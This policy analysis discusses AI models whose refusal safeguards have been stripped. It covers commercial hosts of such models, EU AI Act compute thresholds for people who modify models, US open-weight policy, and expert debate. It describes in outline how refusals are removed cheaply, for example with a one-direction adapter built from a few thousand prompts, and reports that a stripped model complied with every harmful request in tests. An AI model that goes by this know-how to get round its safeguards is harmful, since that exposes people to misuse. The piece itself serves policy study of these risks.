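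Abliteration, the Palo Alto startup, sells access to its stripped GLM-5.3 together with software that lets customers write their own rules for what the model refuses. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, content moderators and defence contractors, among others. A bank could set stricter rules than Z.ai did, and another customer could presumably set none. The company keeps no customer data by default, which protects confidential work but may leave little evidence if somebody misuses the service.

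Commercial hosts are easier to influence than anonymous uploaders because they have staff, customers and bank accounts. Payment processors pressured Civitai into changing its rules. But if payment companies put the same pressure on sellers of stripped models, they would be deciding which lawful software people can buy, and a security firm that lost its supplier might have nowhere to appeal.

### Europe's threshold for people who modify models

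The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. For example, providers must document how they built the model. The most capable models count as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and their providers have further duties.

The tax firm and the maker of a stripped Heron both modify such a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat them as providers themselves if they have significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes that they have if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

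Edits that take little compute fall far below this threshold. By a common estimate, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running it takes two. Suppose Heron, which has eight billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Work | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training Heron: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Three times as much |
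| The threshold, one third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ | Equal |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | One millionth |
| Running 6,000 prompts of 100 tokens to build a one-direction adapter | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ | One 25-millionth |

The tax firm would have to fine-tune Heron on five trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Stripping Heron's refusals also falls far short. An A100 chip running at top speed for a day performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one nine-thousandth of the threshold, and stripping would normally take much less.

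According to the law firm Freshfields, modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the table used about 1/140,000 of the lower threshold.

The amount of computing an edit takes is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's risk. A person can remove almost all of a model's refusals in an afternoon, while a company could use a thousand times as much computing to teach it to write better Dutch. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the test as a case-by-case judgement, with the one-third figure only as a presumption. On that reading, a regulator could argue that stripping a very capable model significantly increased its systemic risk,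 however little computing it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this argument, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold.

Even if someone who stripped a safety edit became a provider, their duties would cover only the modification. The Commission describes these duties mainly as documentation, so the maker of a stripped Heron might have to record the change but not reverse it. Many such people also publish under pseudonyms or live outside the EU.

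The high threshold benefits safety by letting a volunteer repair Heron-Tax and publish the result without a large company's paperwork. Lowering it enough to cover people who strip models would also cover people who repair them, since both can work with the same small amount of computing. A rule based on an edit's effect could separate the two, for example by covering anyone who knowingly removes most refusals from a model above a certain capability. Someone would have to choose the tests, and the rule would need an exception for researchers who strip models to study them.

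The law treats the original developer's later edits differently. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further work by the original provider, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Heron's developer can therefore issue the April edit without legally creating a new model, which gives it one less reason to delay.

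The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For now, the Office has more leverage over a developer's testing before release than over the thousands of people who change the model afterwards.

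### American policy on open weights

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. Review is well timed then because the developer can still withhold the weights. But the developers with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to volunteer, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the US was also considering a harsher measure, a ban on open-weight AI. A ban could stop American companies from releasing new weights and make it harder for them to use Chinese ones, but it could not recall existing downloads. It would also cut off legitimate users from later safety edits if the developer could no longer publish corrected weights.

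David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, opposed such limits. In posts quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". He also saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, and pointed to 15 security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. SiliconANGLE notes that the bug count is one developer's claim, not the result of a controlled test.

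Closed labs have a commercial interest in restricting open models, but their evidence can still be right. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers had removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so it is reasonable to want confirmation from others. The weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat the test.

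### The case for open modification and its critics

Huang argues that open weights spread the benefits and control of AI among more companies and institutions. Startups, universities and public bodies can adapt a capable model without paying to train one. This is a strong reason to let people download and fine-tune models, and the tax firm is an example. It is a weaker reason to host stripped copies, because most of these organisations don't need them.

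*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the teaching company deeplearning.ai, argues that open weights make the technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny. Research on safety edits supports this. Because outside researchers could attack the weights directly, they discovered that many tamper-resistant models were easy to strip. Young also published most of the stripped models from the study of older and newer releases, which lets others check the results. A hub could instead give researchers access on request, but an approval process favours people at well-known institutions, and Hugging Face would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

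The July break-in has become the main example for people who want local control. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, advises security teams to set up an open model on their own machines before they need it. Hugging Face profits from interest in open models, but its account of the failed first attempt is specific and easy to understand. The example is most convincing as an argument against banning open weights. It does less to justify free distribution of stripped models, because the team used GLM-5.2, which already refused very little.

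On the other side, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a hub full of stripped models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering the finished product to everyone because it saves less determined people the trouble. CrowdStrike's George Kurtz also called stripped models "certainly problematic".

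Weidmann answered that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't determine what people will do with it. That is true of any single download, but a policy has to consider all of them together. If a thousand people download a stripped model and one uses it for an attack, the attack matters even if the other 999 did nothing wrong. How much it matters depends on the model's abilities, so a rule that would be excessive for Heron might be reasonable for a model that can break into computers on its own.

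Andy Arditi, whose research on refusal made the stripping tools possible, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn" over whether hubs should host these models. Much of the disagreement is about how many attackers would give up if they couldn't find a ready-made copy, which nobody seems to have measured. Investigators who seize an attacker's computer could help by recording whether the attacker downloaded the model already stripped or stripped it themselves.
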